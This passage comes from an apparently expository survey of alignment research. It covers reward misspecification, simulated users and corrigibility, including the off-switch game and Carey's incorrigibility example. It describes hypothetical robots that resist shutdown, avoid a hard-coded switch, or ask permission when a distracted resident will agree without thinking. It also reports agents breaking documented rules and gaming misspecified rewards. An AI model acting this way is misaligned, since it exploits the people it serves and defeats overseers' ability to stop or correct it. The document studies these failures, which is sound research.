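The other remedy is for the human to check on the robot at regular intervals and either replace its objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The only safe response would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise mentioned ones.

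An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it uses. If the objective lists the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then small efficient changes that improve the objective also improve true utility. The human updates the list as the sensitivities change. In the flat that starts with 2 square metres for work, 2 for cooking and 8 for play, an extra square metre is worth twice as much for work or cooking as for play, so the resident lists work and cooking. The robot shifts space to them until all three areas reach 4 square metres, and the resident should stop it then. If the resident waits until the play area is below about 0.9 square metres, they would have been better off without the robot.

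The resident must therefore know which of all their concerns matter most at the moment, including those they cannot write into the objective. They must also react before the robot has gone too far, and the robot must not interfere with the update. Even if the resident does all this, a robot with a goal of its own undermines the guarantee, because it can take over the play area for parcels without improving anything on the resident's list.

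Combining the remedies gives a stronger result, in which utility converges to the best possible value, but only if the assumptions behind both hold. At each step, the human lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while holding the rest fixed.

Later experiments suggest that updating helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of feedback, using a fixed reward model to represent what the human actually wants. The harm from over-optimising the learned reward shrank over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

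People may also stop checking what the agent does. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that new users let an agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The paper also tested agents on tasks where a documented rule made the user's instruction impossible to carry out. When run with software that pushed them to persist, the agents broke the rule 41.7% of the time when the simulated user asked questions, 53.7% when the user was quiet and 65.3% when the user delegated the decision. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model therefore has to be active as well as present.

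An agent could reduce this burden by asking about what it hasn't been told, but *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom ask when their constraints are unclear. An agent could also look for the answer itself. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the user left a requirement unstated but the agent could discover it by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

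### How harm grows with optimisation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the video game Riverraid. They then scored each agent on a separate true reward. These agents also had no goal of their own.

| Flaw in the reward | Example | Rewards that led to a drop in true reward |
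|---|---|---|
| Right concerns, wrong importance | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

This fits the idea that misjudging a concern's importance does less harm than leaving the concern out, but nine rewards is a small sample and the categories don't match omission exactly. The count also understates the harm from misjudged importance. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that undervalued smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward, although Pan and colleagues' summary lists that case as harmless.

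In the COVID simulation, the agent set the level of social distancing to balance public health against the economy. The true reward also included political cost, which the agent's reward left out. Agents with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were obvious signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public might resist such a policy.

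In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commuting time because some passengers were stuck on the slip road.

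Such shifts were sudden in four of the nine cases, with true reward dropping sharply once the network passed a certain size. A designer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had little warning. Even a strong positive correlation between the two rewards did not always prevent true reward from falling. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

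The learned reward in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has the opposite problem to an omission, because it includes a spurious feature. Another example in the paper shows how such a reward can fail even though it is correlated with acceptance. A language model gives one of three answers, which people would accept 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. It initially gives the first two with probability 49% each and the third with probability 2%. The third answer's spurious feature raises its learned reward to 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the first answer and 0.48 for the second. Training multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. The paper gives results for the two extremes, and its formula gives the values between them.

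| λ | Share of the third answer | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 74.3% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82.4% |
| 0.03 | 7% | 86.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 78.4% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 55.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 40% |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Once the second has almost disappeared, further optimisation mostly replaces the first answer with the third.

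A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), tries to establish how far optimisation can safely go. It finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the learned reward and K measures how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. Increasing K much beyond log M risks lowering the true reward. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the paper's experiments, only about doubles the useful K and raises the gain by about 40%. The comparisons in those experiments came from a large reward model that was treated as the true reward, so they reflected everything that counted. Any number of comparisons from people who never see the play area would not reveal its importance.

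*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, an agent whose objective contains even a little of this information can do better than an uninformed policy if designers limit the agent's capability by the right amount, but the proof does not specify that amount.

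Whether an agent needs an "impractical" amount of information depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. Suppose true reward can be at most 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated reward would score about 0.01, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of achieving any particular outcome. The formula from Marklund and colleagues then requires at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical photograph. They reach far larger figures by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to describe. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. An agent would need less information than the formula implies if it could infer from the resident's care for the baby's sleep that the baby also needs somewhere to play.

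## Errors in predicting how people will act

A robot can know exactly what the resident wants and still fail them if its plan relies on a response they don't give. The robot has to predict that response using the same behaviour model that it uses to infer wants from choices. Some measures of a person's power also depend on this model.

Suppose chilled groceries arrive for the resident. The robot serves only the resident (w = 1), and its model of the resident's preferences is correct. It can wait at the kitchen door until the resident lets it in, or put the food in a cool box in the hall. The table gives the resident's welfare.

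| Plan | Resident responds promptly | Resident doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the kitchen door | 8 | 1 |
| Use the cool box | 5 | 3 |

A robot that assumes the resident will do whatever is best expects a utility of 8 from waiting at the door, so it waits. But the resident is wearing headphones, so the food gets warm and they end up with 1, the worst of the four outcomes. If p is the chance of a prompt response, waiting is worth 1 + 7p and using the cool box is worth 3 + 2p, so waiting is better only when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.1, waiting is worth 1.7 and the cool box 3.2.

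The example adapts one from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which contrasts it with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In that game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only raise the agent's score. When the players share a payoff, a mistake that the agent didn't expect hurts both.

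Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. In one kitchen they had learned to use only one of the two pots, and they stood waiting for soup from it while their partner filled the other. Agents trained with an imitation of human play did better. The pattern was the same but weaker with sixty human players, perhaps because people learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt. Using a poor model of the partner could also be worse than assuming a perfect partner, because a planner that relied on a slightly wrong imitation got stuck in loops.

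*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the imitations with the original recordings and found that they did not cover the full range of human play. Later Overcooked research therefore trains agents with more varied partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) generates these partners from simulated players and a little human data, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training.

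### Training assistants with simulated users

Developers of language-model assistants have the same problem. An assistant that learns from whole conversations has to be trained with someone in the user's role. Real people are slow and expensive, so developers usually have another language model play the user. In practice, this simulated user is the assistant's behaviour model, because it determines what follows each reply.

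Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. Every assistant began as the same small 3-billion-parameter model, and every simulated user came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. For the basic version, the researchers told this model to play a user with a particular aim, such as making a text more concise. A second version opened with a real person's first message, and a third took on a random personality, such as an impatient one. For the last version, they trained the model further on real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. This *fitted* user withholds information and writes ambiguously, much as people do.

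After each conversation, two other language models scored the assistant from 0 to 10. These judges knew the user's aim, which the assistant had to infer. The judges and their rubric stayed the same throughout, so all the assistants learned from the same standard of what serves a user. This standard corresponds to Û_H. Only the way the simulated users acted on their aims changed, so any difference in how the trained assistants serve real people must come from the behaviour model.

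Suh and colleagues had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. On each of at least five turns, participants chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user beat the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance. The assistant trained with the fitted user beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time. Both of these results were statistically significant. Training with the role-played user, a poor model of behaviour, therefore did not noticeably help or harm people compared with no training.

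Participants often found that the role-play-trained assistant was thorough but stiff and used too many bullet points. They described the other assistant as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found its answers too long when they wanted something brief.

The study with people covered only the basic role-played user. For the other simulated users, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and other language models check it against a list of about eleven requirements. The table's last three columns give the judges' scores, converted to a 100-point scale, when each assistant talked to a particular simulated user.

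| Simulated user in training | WildBench wins over untrained | WildBench requirements met | Score with basic role-played user | Score with fitted user | Score with second fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-played | 55.4% | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Varied personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
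| Fitted | 68.4% | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

WildBench comes from the same source as the fitted user's training data, which could bias the result towards that assistant, but the study with people found a difference in the same direction. The fitted user helped most with creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference to mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user reacts.

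The score columns show that a developer who tested only with the basic role-played user could easily miss the problem. In that test, the assistant that trained with the basic user scores 88.5, almost level with the best assistant's 88.7. With the fitted user, it scores 72.9, almost ten points behind the best. The results with the second fitted user, which was built from later conversations with other assistants and which none of the assistants had trained with, rule out the possibility that the best assistant had merely learned the quirks of the simulated user it trained with. The best assistant's lead over the one whose simulated user opened with a real message also grew as conversations with the fitted user went on, because each awkward follow-up took the weaker assistant further from anything it had met in training.

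Using a more capable model to role-play the user did not solve the problem. When Suh and colleagues switched to a newer model of 32 billion parameters to role-play users with varied personalities, the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained one went from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Simulated users fitted to records of real users gave win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so size helped there, but only between 14 and 32 billion. Presumably a larger model learns more from those records, which a role-playing model doesn't have, however capable it is.

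The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of variety, because a fitted user is both more realistic and less predictable, and an assistant might benefit from any unpredictable partner. Varied personalities helped, but they closed only part of the gap. The assistants were also very small by 2026 standards, so the effect on leading models could be larger or smaller. A fitted user's records come from conversations with older assistants, and as training changes the assistant, it may start to create situations that those records don't cover.

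### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between real and simulated customers on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares the people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o.

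| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers before the agent asked, and they seldom complained when it made a mistake. This made the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. These rates come from an automatic check of the final database, which is a rough guide because people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. On an overall 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against one another.

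One of their results seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' findings. UserLM-8B, a simulator fitted to WildChat by much the same method, scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. The agent did worse with UserLM-8B than with people, and the simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues put this down to difficulty in following complex role instructions. The tasks also differ, since WildChat users bring their own loosely defined aims while a τ-bench customer must follow a detailed script. A model fitted to people in one setting may predict them badly in another, so a delivery company couldn't assume that records from offices would help its robot predict people in flats.

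*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) points out that if a simulated user forgets part of its task, a good assistant appears to fail, and if the simulated user doesn't interact as people do, the results may not carry over to people. Fixing one fault can worsen another. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had found, some habits became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

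Later work automates the search for less cooperative simulated users. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personalities. They kept the versions whose simulated users came closest to real conversations and covered the most varied behaviour. One simulated customer might refuse to give an order number at first, and another might answer only one question at a time. They then trained one agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new users. Over 239 live chats with 36 people, task success was 29.5% for the first agent and 36.4% for the second, and unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. With roughly 120 chats per agent, chance could easily explain the seven-point difference in success. The drop in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence,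 and it may matter more to customers, since an unwanted action can mean a cancelled order.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a user simulator from human conversations and people's own reports of what they were thinking, and trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher with all nine. Phan and colleagues did not test these agents on people. They also report that an agent's success rate on τ-bench rises from 63.6% with people to between 82.4% and 84.4% with leading models as the user. Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6%, although the two papers name different agents. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human result, part of this larger gap may come from their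 newer agent.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) have a fitted user model privately rate each reply it receives. Using these ratings as the training reward removes the need for separate judges and cuts computation by more than half. But one model then supplies both the human term and the predicted behaviour, which Suh and colleagues' design keeps separate, so a gap in that model's data can distort both.

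### When a crude model of the person is enough

A wrong behaviour model does no harm if it leads to the same plan as a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop et al., 2024) applies this idea to tasks such as physiotherapy, where people must work for a long time before they see much benefit. At each step, the agent can do nothing, make the person briefly less short-sighted (for instance, by having them imagine the future), or make the effort feel less burdensome (for instance, by offering a badge).

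The agent models the person as moving through a chain of stages towards recovery. Exercising may move them forward a stage, while skipping may move them back or lead them to quit. The modelled person plans perfectly but discounts the future too steeply or finds the exercises too unpleasant. The best way to help such a person always follows the same pattern. The agent does nothing when the person is far from the goal, because no intervention would work or be worthwhile. It intervenes in the middle stages, and the person carries on unaided near the goal.

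Nofshin and colleagues proved that whenever the best help for a more complicated person has this three-part form, some version of the chain leads the agent to the same help. Suppose a patient exercises with a reminder from stage 3 onwards and without one from stage 6. If reminders have little downside and are the only help available, a model only needs to get those two stages right, even if it attributes the patient's behaviour to short-sightedness when the real cause is pain. The theorem guarantees that a suitable chain exists, but the agent still has to find it from data and know how the patient's condition corresponds to a stage.

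They also simulated people who broke these conditions. When people occasionally made random slips, the agent's reward in the sixth episode was −7.2, compared with −16.0 for the best of five other methods. With frequent slips, the two rewards were about equal, at −24.3 and −23.4. The simple model mostly performed well in the other tests too, but it did clearly worse when the agent misjudged how far the person was from the goal. With a large error, its reward was −35.8, compared with −24.5 for the best alternative.

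Much of the simple model's advantage is that it learns quickly. A method that learns without any model of the person needed hundreds of episodes to do better than chance, and a real patient would have given up long before then. The evidence is limited, though, because Nofshin and colleagues broke only one assumption at a time, simulated all of the patients, and left out of the reported results those who could not have reached their goal even with ideal help.

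### When a wrong ranking serves people better

If people make mistakes, an assistant with the wrong preferences can sometimes help them more than one with the right preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that shortlist a few options for a person to choose from.

In one example, a driver's true ranking of three routes, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3, but 10% of the time the driver mistakes route 2 for the best. A map app with the correct ranking and room for two suggestions shows routes 1 and 2, so the driver still chooses wrongly 10% of the time. An app that wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2 shows routes 1 and 3. The driver never confuses those two, so always takes route 1.

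The noisily rational model shows when this works. Suppose the shortlist contains the person's favourite and one other option that is worse by d. The person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βd)), so the expected loss is

d ÷ (1 + exp(βd))

With β = 1, an alternative 1 point worse than the favourite causes an expected loss of 0.27, while one 4 points worse causes a loss of only 0.07, because the person hardly ever picks it. Replacing the first with the second therefore helps. But if the alternative is only 0.1 points worse than the favourite, the expected loss is 0.05, and replacing it with one that is 1 point worse raises the loss to 0.27. The loss peaks when the alternative is about d = 1.28/β points worse. Below that point, making the alternative worse increases the loss from each mistake faster than it reduces the chance of a mistake. Song and colleagues prove a matching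 result, in which swapping two options in the assistant's ranking hurts the person if both lie within about 1.27/β of the favourite.

Moving the person's favourite option down the assistant's ranking always hurts the person, but swapping two options that are equally worthless to the person always helps, unless the person can't tell them apart. Both results have been proved. If only the favourite has any value, the best assistant ranks it first and everything else in the reverse of the person's order. Swapping two options of intermediate value helps if the person is fairly accurate, another option is worth far more than those two, and the two are far enough apart in the person's own ranking. A very error-prone person usually does better with the correct ranking.

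All of this depends on the assistant showing the options it ranks highest. An assistant that knew both the driver's preferences and the driver's typical mistake would show routes 1 and 3 on purpose, or only route 1. The wrong ranking helps because it happens to make up for the missing behaviour model, much as one error offset another with the tea and coffee drinkers. To rely on this, a designer would need to know how people choose, and would then have no need for the wrong ranking.

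The same paper considers one assistant serving people with different tastes. A fixed shortlist can always achieve the highest total welfare, but it may leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen without help. In some cases, only an assistant that varies its suggestions at random benefits everyone. Song and colleagues also used survey data on sushi preferences to simulate diners choosing from a menu cut from five kinds to three. Once the diners chose accurately enough, further accuracy reduced the share who gained from the shorter menu, because it prevented fewer mistakes and could still leave out their favourite.

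### What an own goal would change

The agents in these studies serve the person or a shared task, so their w is close to 1. Nofshin and colleagues' agent has something like a small goal of its own, because it loses reward each time it intervenes. If the provider rather than the patient bears that loss, it effectively lowers w. When the loss is large, the agent waits until the patient is closer to recovery, so some patients it could have helped give up first.

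The earlier bound on harm assumed that the robot forecasts its own reward correctly, but a wrong model of human behaviour makes that forecast wrong too. The bound still holds if the selfish robot in the comparison makes the same forecasting errors, because the robot's *predicted* sacrifice of its own reward then can't be negative. The resident is at most 2ε worse off than with that selfish robot, where ε now includes errors about what the resident will do. The bound is weaker if the selfish robot predicts people correctly. If forecasts of the robot's own reward are wrong by up to ε_A, the possible loss grows by 2ε_A(1 − w)/w, which is 18 times ε_A at w = 0.1.

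When a robot also has its own goal, better predictions can hurt the person. At w = 1 with correct preferences, an accurate behaviour model can only help, because the robot picks whichever plan is best given what the person will really do. Suppose the parcel robot from the first example, for which the living-room route is worth 3 points more than the kitchen route on its own goal and 5 points less to the resident, needs permission to use the living room and loses 0.1 points on its own goal by asking. The resident normally refuses, but says yes without thinking when they are on the phone. A robot that expects the resident to think carefully and refuse never asks, and uses the kitchen. At w = 0.2, a robot that predicts the resident correctly waits until they are on the phone and then asks, and the resident loses 5 points. The robot stops doing this only when w is above about 0.37.

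## Whether a partly human-serving agent accepts correction

The resident could limit the damage from most modelling errors by stopping the robot in time, if it lets them. A robot that gives weight to the resident's welfare has a reason to allow this, because a person who stops it probably knows something it doesn't. Its own goal and errors in its model of the human make it less likely to do so.

### Why an unsure robot defers

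The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised for the case w = 1, involves one robot, one human and one plan. The plan is worth u to the human. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

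Suppose the robot plans to clear the resident's shoe rack out of the hall. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the resident would gain 5 points from the wider hall, and a 20% chance that they would lose 4 because they want the rack where it is. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 points on average. If the robot proposes the plan and waits for an answer, a resident who decides correctly will allow it if they would gain and stop it if they would lose, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4.

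Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even when it is nearly sure the plan is good. The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about u. If the switch tripped at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

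A robot that is certain of u can learn nothing from the human and can only lose from their mistakes, so it has reason to wait only if the human makes none. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of the human's wishes and knows the human is irrational. Not deferring is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

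They also worked out the gain from waiting for a noisily rational human. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness is the average rise in the chance of approval for each extra point of u. Greater uncertainty favours waiting, but only if the human is more likely to approve when u is higher.

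In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) identifies another way people can look unreliable. Someone choosing between two options they find incomparable may answer differently on different days. A robot that assumes everyone can rank every pair of options will interpret this as irrationality, and so will have less reason to defer.

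### The limit when the robot has its own goal

Now suppose that clearing the hall also earns the robot a points on its own goal, because it can carry parcels faster. The resident stops it exactly when u is negative. If the resident would have approved, waiting and acting lead to the same result. If the resident stops the robot, its own goal loses (1 − w)·a, and the human term gains w times the harm that the plan would have done. Let h be the average harm in those cases. Waiting is better when

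(1 − w)·a < w·h, or equivalently a < (w/(1 − w))·h

With h = 4, the limit on a is 4 at w = 0.5 and about 0.44 at w = 0.1. This is the same threshold as for any other favour, because when the robot accepts a stop, it loses a and the human gains h in expectation.

The limit doesn't depend on how likely the resident is to stop the robot, because both the robot's loss and the resident's benefit arise only if the resident stops it. The limit is the same whether the robot is 99% sure or 1% sure that the resident will stop it.

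The robot's own gain, a, has to include everything it loses when it is off. If it would otherwise deliver 40 more parcels that day, worth one point each, a is at least 40, and the robot accepts a stop only if w is above 40/44, or about 0.91. If the resident can instead reject a single plan and leave the robot running, a is only the gain from that plan. An agent with a low weight may therefore let a person reject one of its plans even if it would resist being switched off.

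The robot has to use its own estimates of the harm and of the resident's reliability. The limit is proportional to the estimated harm, so halving the estimate halves the limit. For reliability, let q be the chance that the resident mistakenly stops a good plan. The average harm avoided per stop is then

(0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × q × 5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × q)

This replaces h in the limit. It is 4 if q = 0, about 1.43 if q = 0.1, and 0 if q = 0.2. The table gives the largest gain to the robot at which it still asks.

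| Weight w | Correct estimates (h = 4, q = 0) | Robot estimates the harm at 2 | Robot believes q = 0.1 | Robot believes q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 18 | 12.9 | 0 |

If the robot believes that q is above 0.2, it acts without asking even at w = 1. It is safer for the resident if the robot trusts them too much than too little. As long as their true error rate is below 20%, they benefit on average when the robot waits, whatever it believes about them.

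The most serious difficulty is that the robot decides whether to accept correction using the same estimate that may need correcting. A robot that underestimates how much the resident wants the rack is both more likely to choose the plan and less likely to let the resident veto it. If its model leaves out the rack, it treats every objection as a mistake, and it prefers not to ask even at w = 1 if it expects any objections.

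### When disobedience pays

Milli and colleagues study orders instead of an off switch. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to follow it or take the action it estimates the human would like best. The human's reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, such as its speed and noise, and the robot infers the weights from the orders.

A robot can gain an autonomy advantage over plain obedience only if it sometimes disobeys. With a correct model, the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational, because every set of preference weights that explains such a person's past orders also makes the latest order the best action. If the human is not perfectly rational, a robot whose estimate converges on the true weights eventually gains the largest possible advantage and obeys only the orders that are best for the person. This eventual advantage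 is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to reach it because the person's orders are weaker evidence of the weights.

How the robot forms its estimate affects its early behaviour. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate (the weights that make the orders most probable, ignoring any initial beliefs) follows the first order it receives as long as some weights would make that order best. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot follows the first order whenever any robot that infers weights from orders would. A fully Bayesian robot may refuse the first order because of its initial beliefs, although it does better on average if those beliefs are correct.

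A wrong rationality level also leaves the maximum likelihood robot's behaviour unchanged at w = 1, because it changes only the scale of the inferred weights. The Bayesian robot's behaviour can change, because a wrong rationality level alters how far the orders can shift its initial beliefs.

That protection doesn't carry over to a mixed objective. If a robot thinks the human is twice as erratic as they really are, it infers weights twice as large. This doubles the estimated harm of a bad plan but leaves the predicted chance of each human choice the same, so the limit on a also doubles. Thinking the human is twice as reliable as they really are halves the limit. An error that makes no difference to a robot serving only the human can therefore determine whether a robot that also has its own goal accepts a stop.

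Errors in the list of features matter whatever weight the agent gives the human's utility. In simulations with ten actions and ten true features, Milli and colleagues gave the robot too many features or too few. With superfluous features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list and eventually reached the maximum advantage. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, although obeying may serve the human better in that case. They conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model.

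A proposed test for missing features has the robot obey every order for an initial period. For each order, the robot computes a maximum likelihood estimate of the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate recommends the action the human ordered. If the robot's list of features is complete, the two should almost always match. If they match too rarely, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

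Suppose the delivery robot's model includes only the length of a route, and it can choose from routes of 5, 8 and 12 metres. The resident orders the 8-metre route because it avoids the sleeping baby. No weight on length can make this route the best, since someone who likes short routes would choose 5 metres and someone who likes long ones would choose 12. A few such orders would show that the model is missing a feature. In the simulations, a test based on the first ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were missing.

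### Errors that remove the reason to obey

The test can't detect every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games.) The human orders the good action every time, and the robot predicts these orders perfectly. It passes the test, takes over, and does the bad action from then on. If the good action is "shut down", the robot will ignore that order permanently.

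In Carey's main example, a robot has a safe option worth 1 to everyone and a risky option worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the rest. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in its programming makes the robot treat the −50 as +54. With this error, the robot takes the risky option whatever the human orders, because it believes it is better for everyone. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which reduces the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected result is negative.

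Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't change the outcome, because the faulty robot understands the order but is certain that shutting down would be worse for the human. Carey adds that a wrong prior (the robot's initial probabilities for what the human wants) could have the same effect. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. don't apply in such cases because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct.

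If designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe option and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a robot that knows about the hard-coding may look for a way to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly matches what it expects to lose by shutting down leaves it nearly indifferent, so even a trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

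Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, not on all of the robot's reward and beliefs being right. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

### Repeated tasks and costly questions

The basic game has a single round and asking has no downside, but neither is true for a household assistant. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible plans. It proposes the first, and the human orders it to switch off. Even a robot at w = 1 may prefer to stay on, because the order shows only that the first plan is bad, and the second might be good. Adding a third reply, "not this, but stay on", solves the problem if the human uses it correctly, because an order to switch off then implies that the second plan isn't worth trying either.

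Questions also take up people's time. Suppose the resident loses 0.5 points by answering each question. If the robot expects to prevent harm in one case out of five, the resident loses 2.5 points in answers for each harm prevented, and the limit on a at w = 0.5 drops from 4 to 1.5. If only one plan in ten would do harm, the resident loses 5 points for each harm prevented, which is more than the 4 points saved, so even a robot at w = 1 shouldn't ask. Breaking a long plan into small steps makes each step easier to judge but requires more questions.

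These failures are fairly mild at w = 1. The robot idles, proposes something else or skips a question that seems unnecessary, but it has no reason to carry out a plan that a reliable human has just rejected. A robot that also has a goal of its own does have such a reason whenever a is above the limit.

### Misleading signals

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines what happens when the robot isn't sure that a person's answer reflects their preferences. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is only slightly better.

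Now suppose that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she wants, because the assistant mishears her or she misjudges her wishes. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. A sufficiently confident assistant will ignore her answer if there is any chance that it is misleading, however small.

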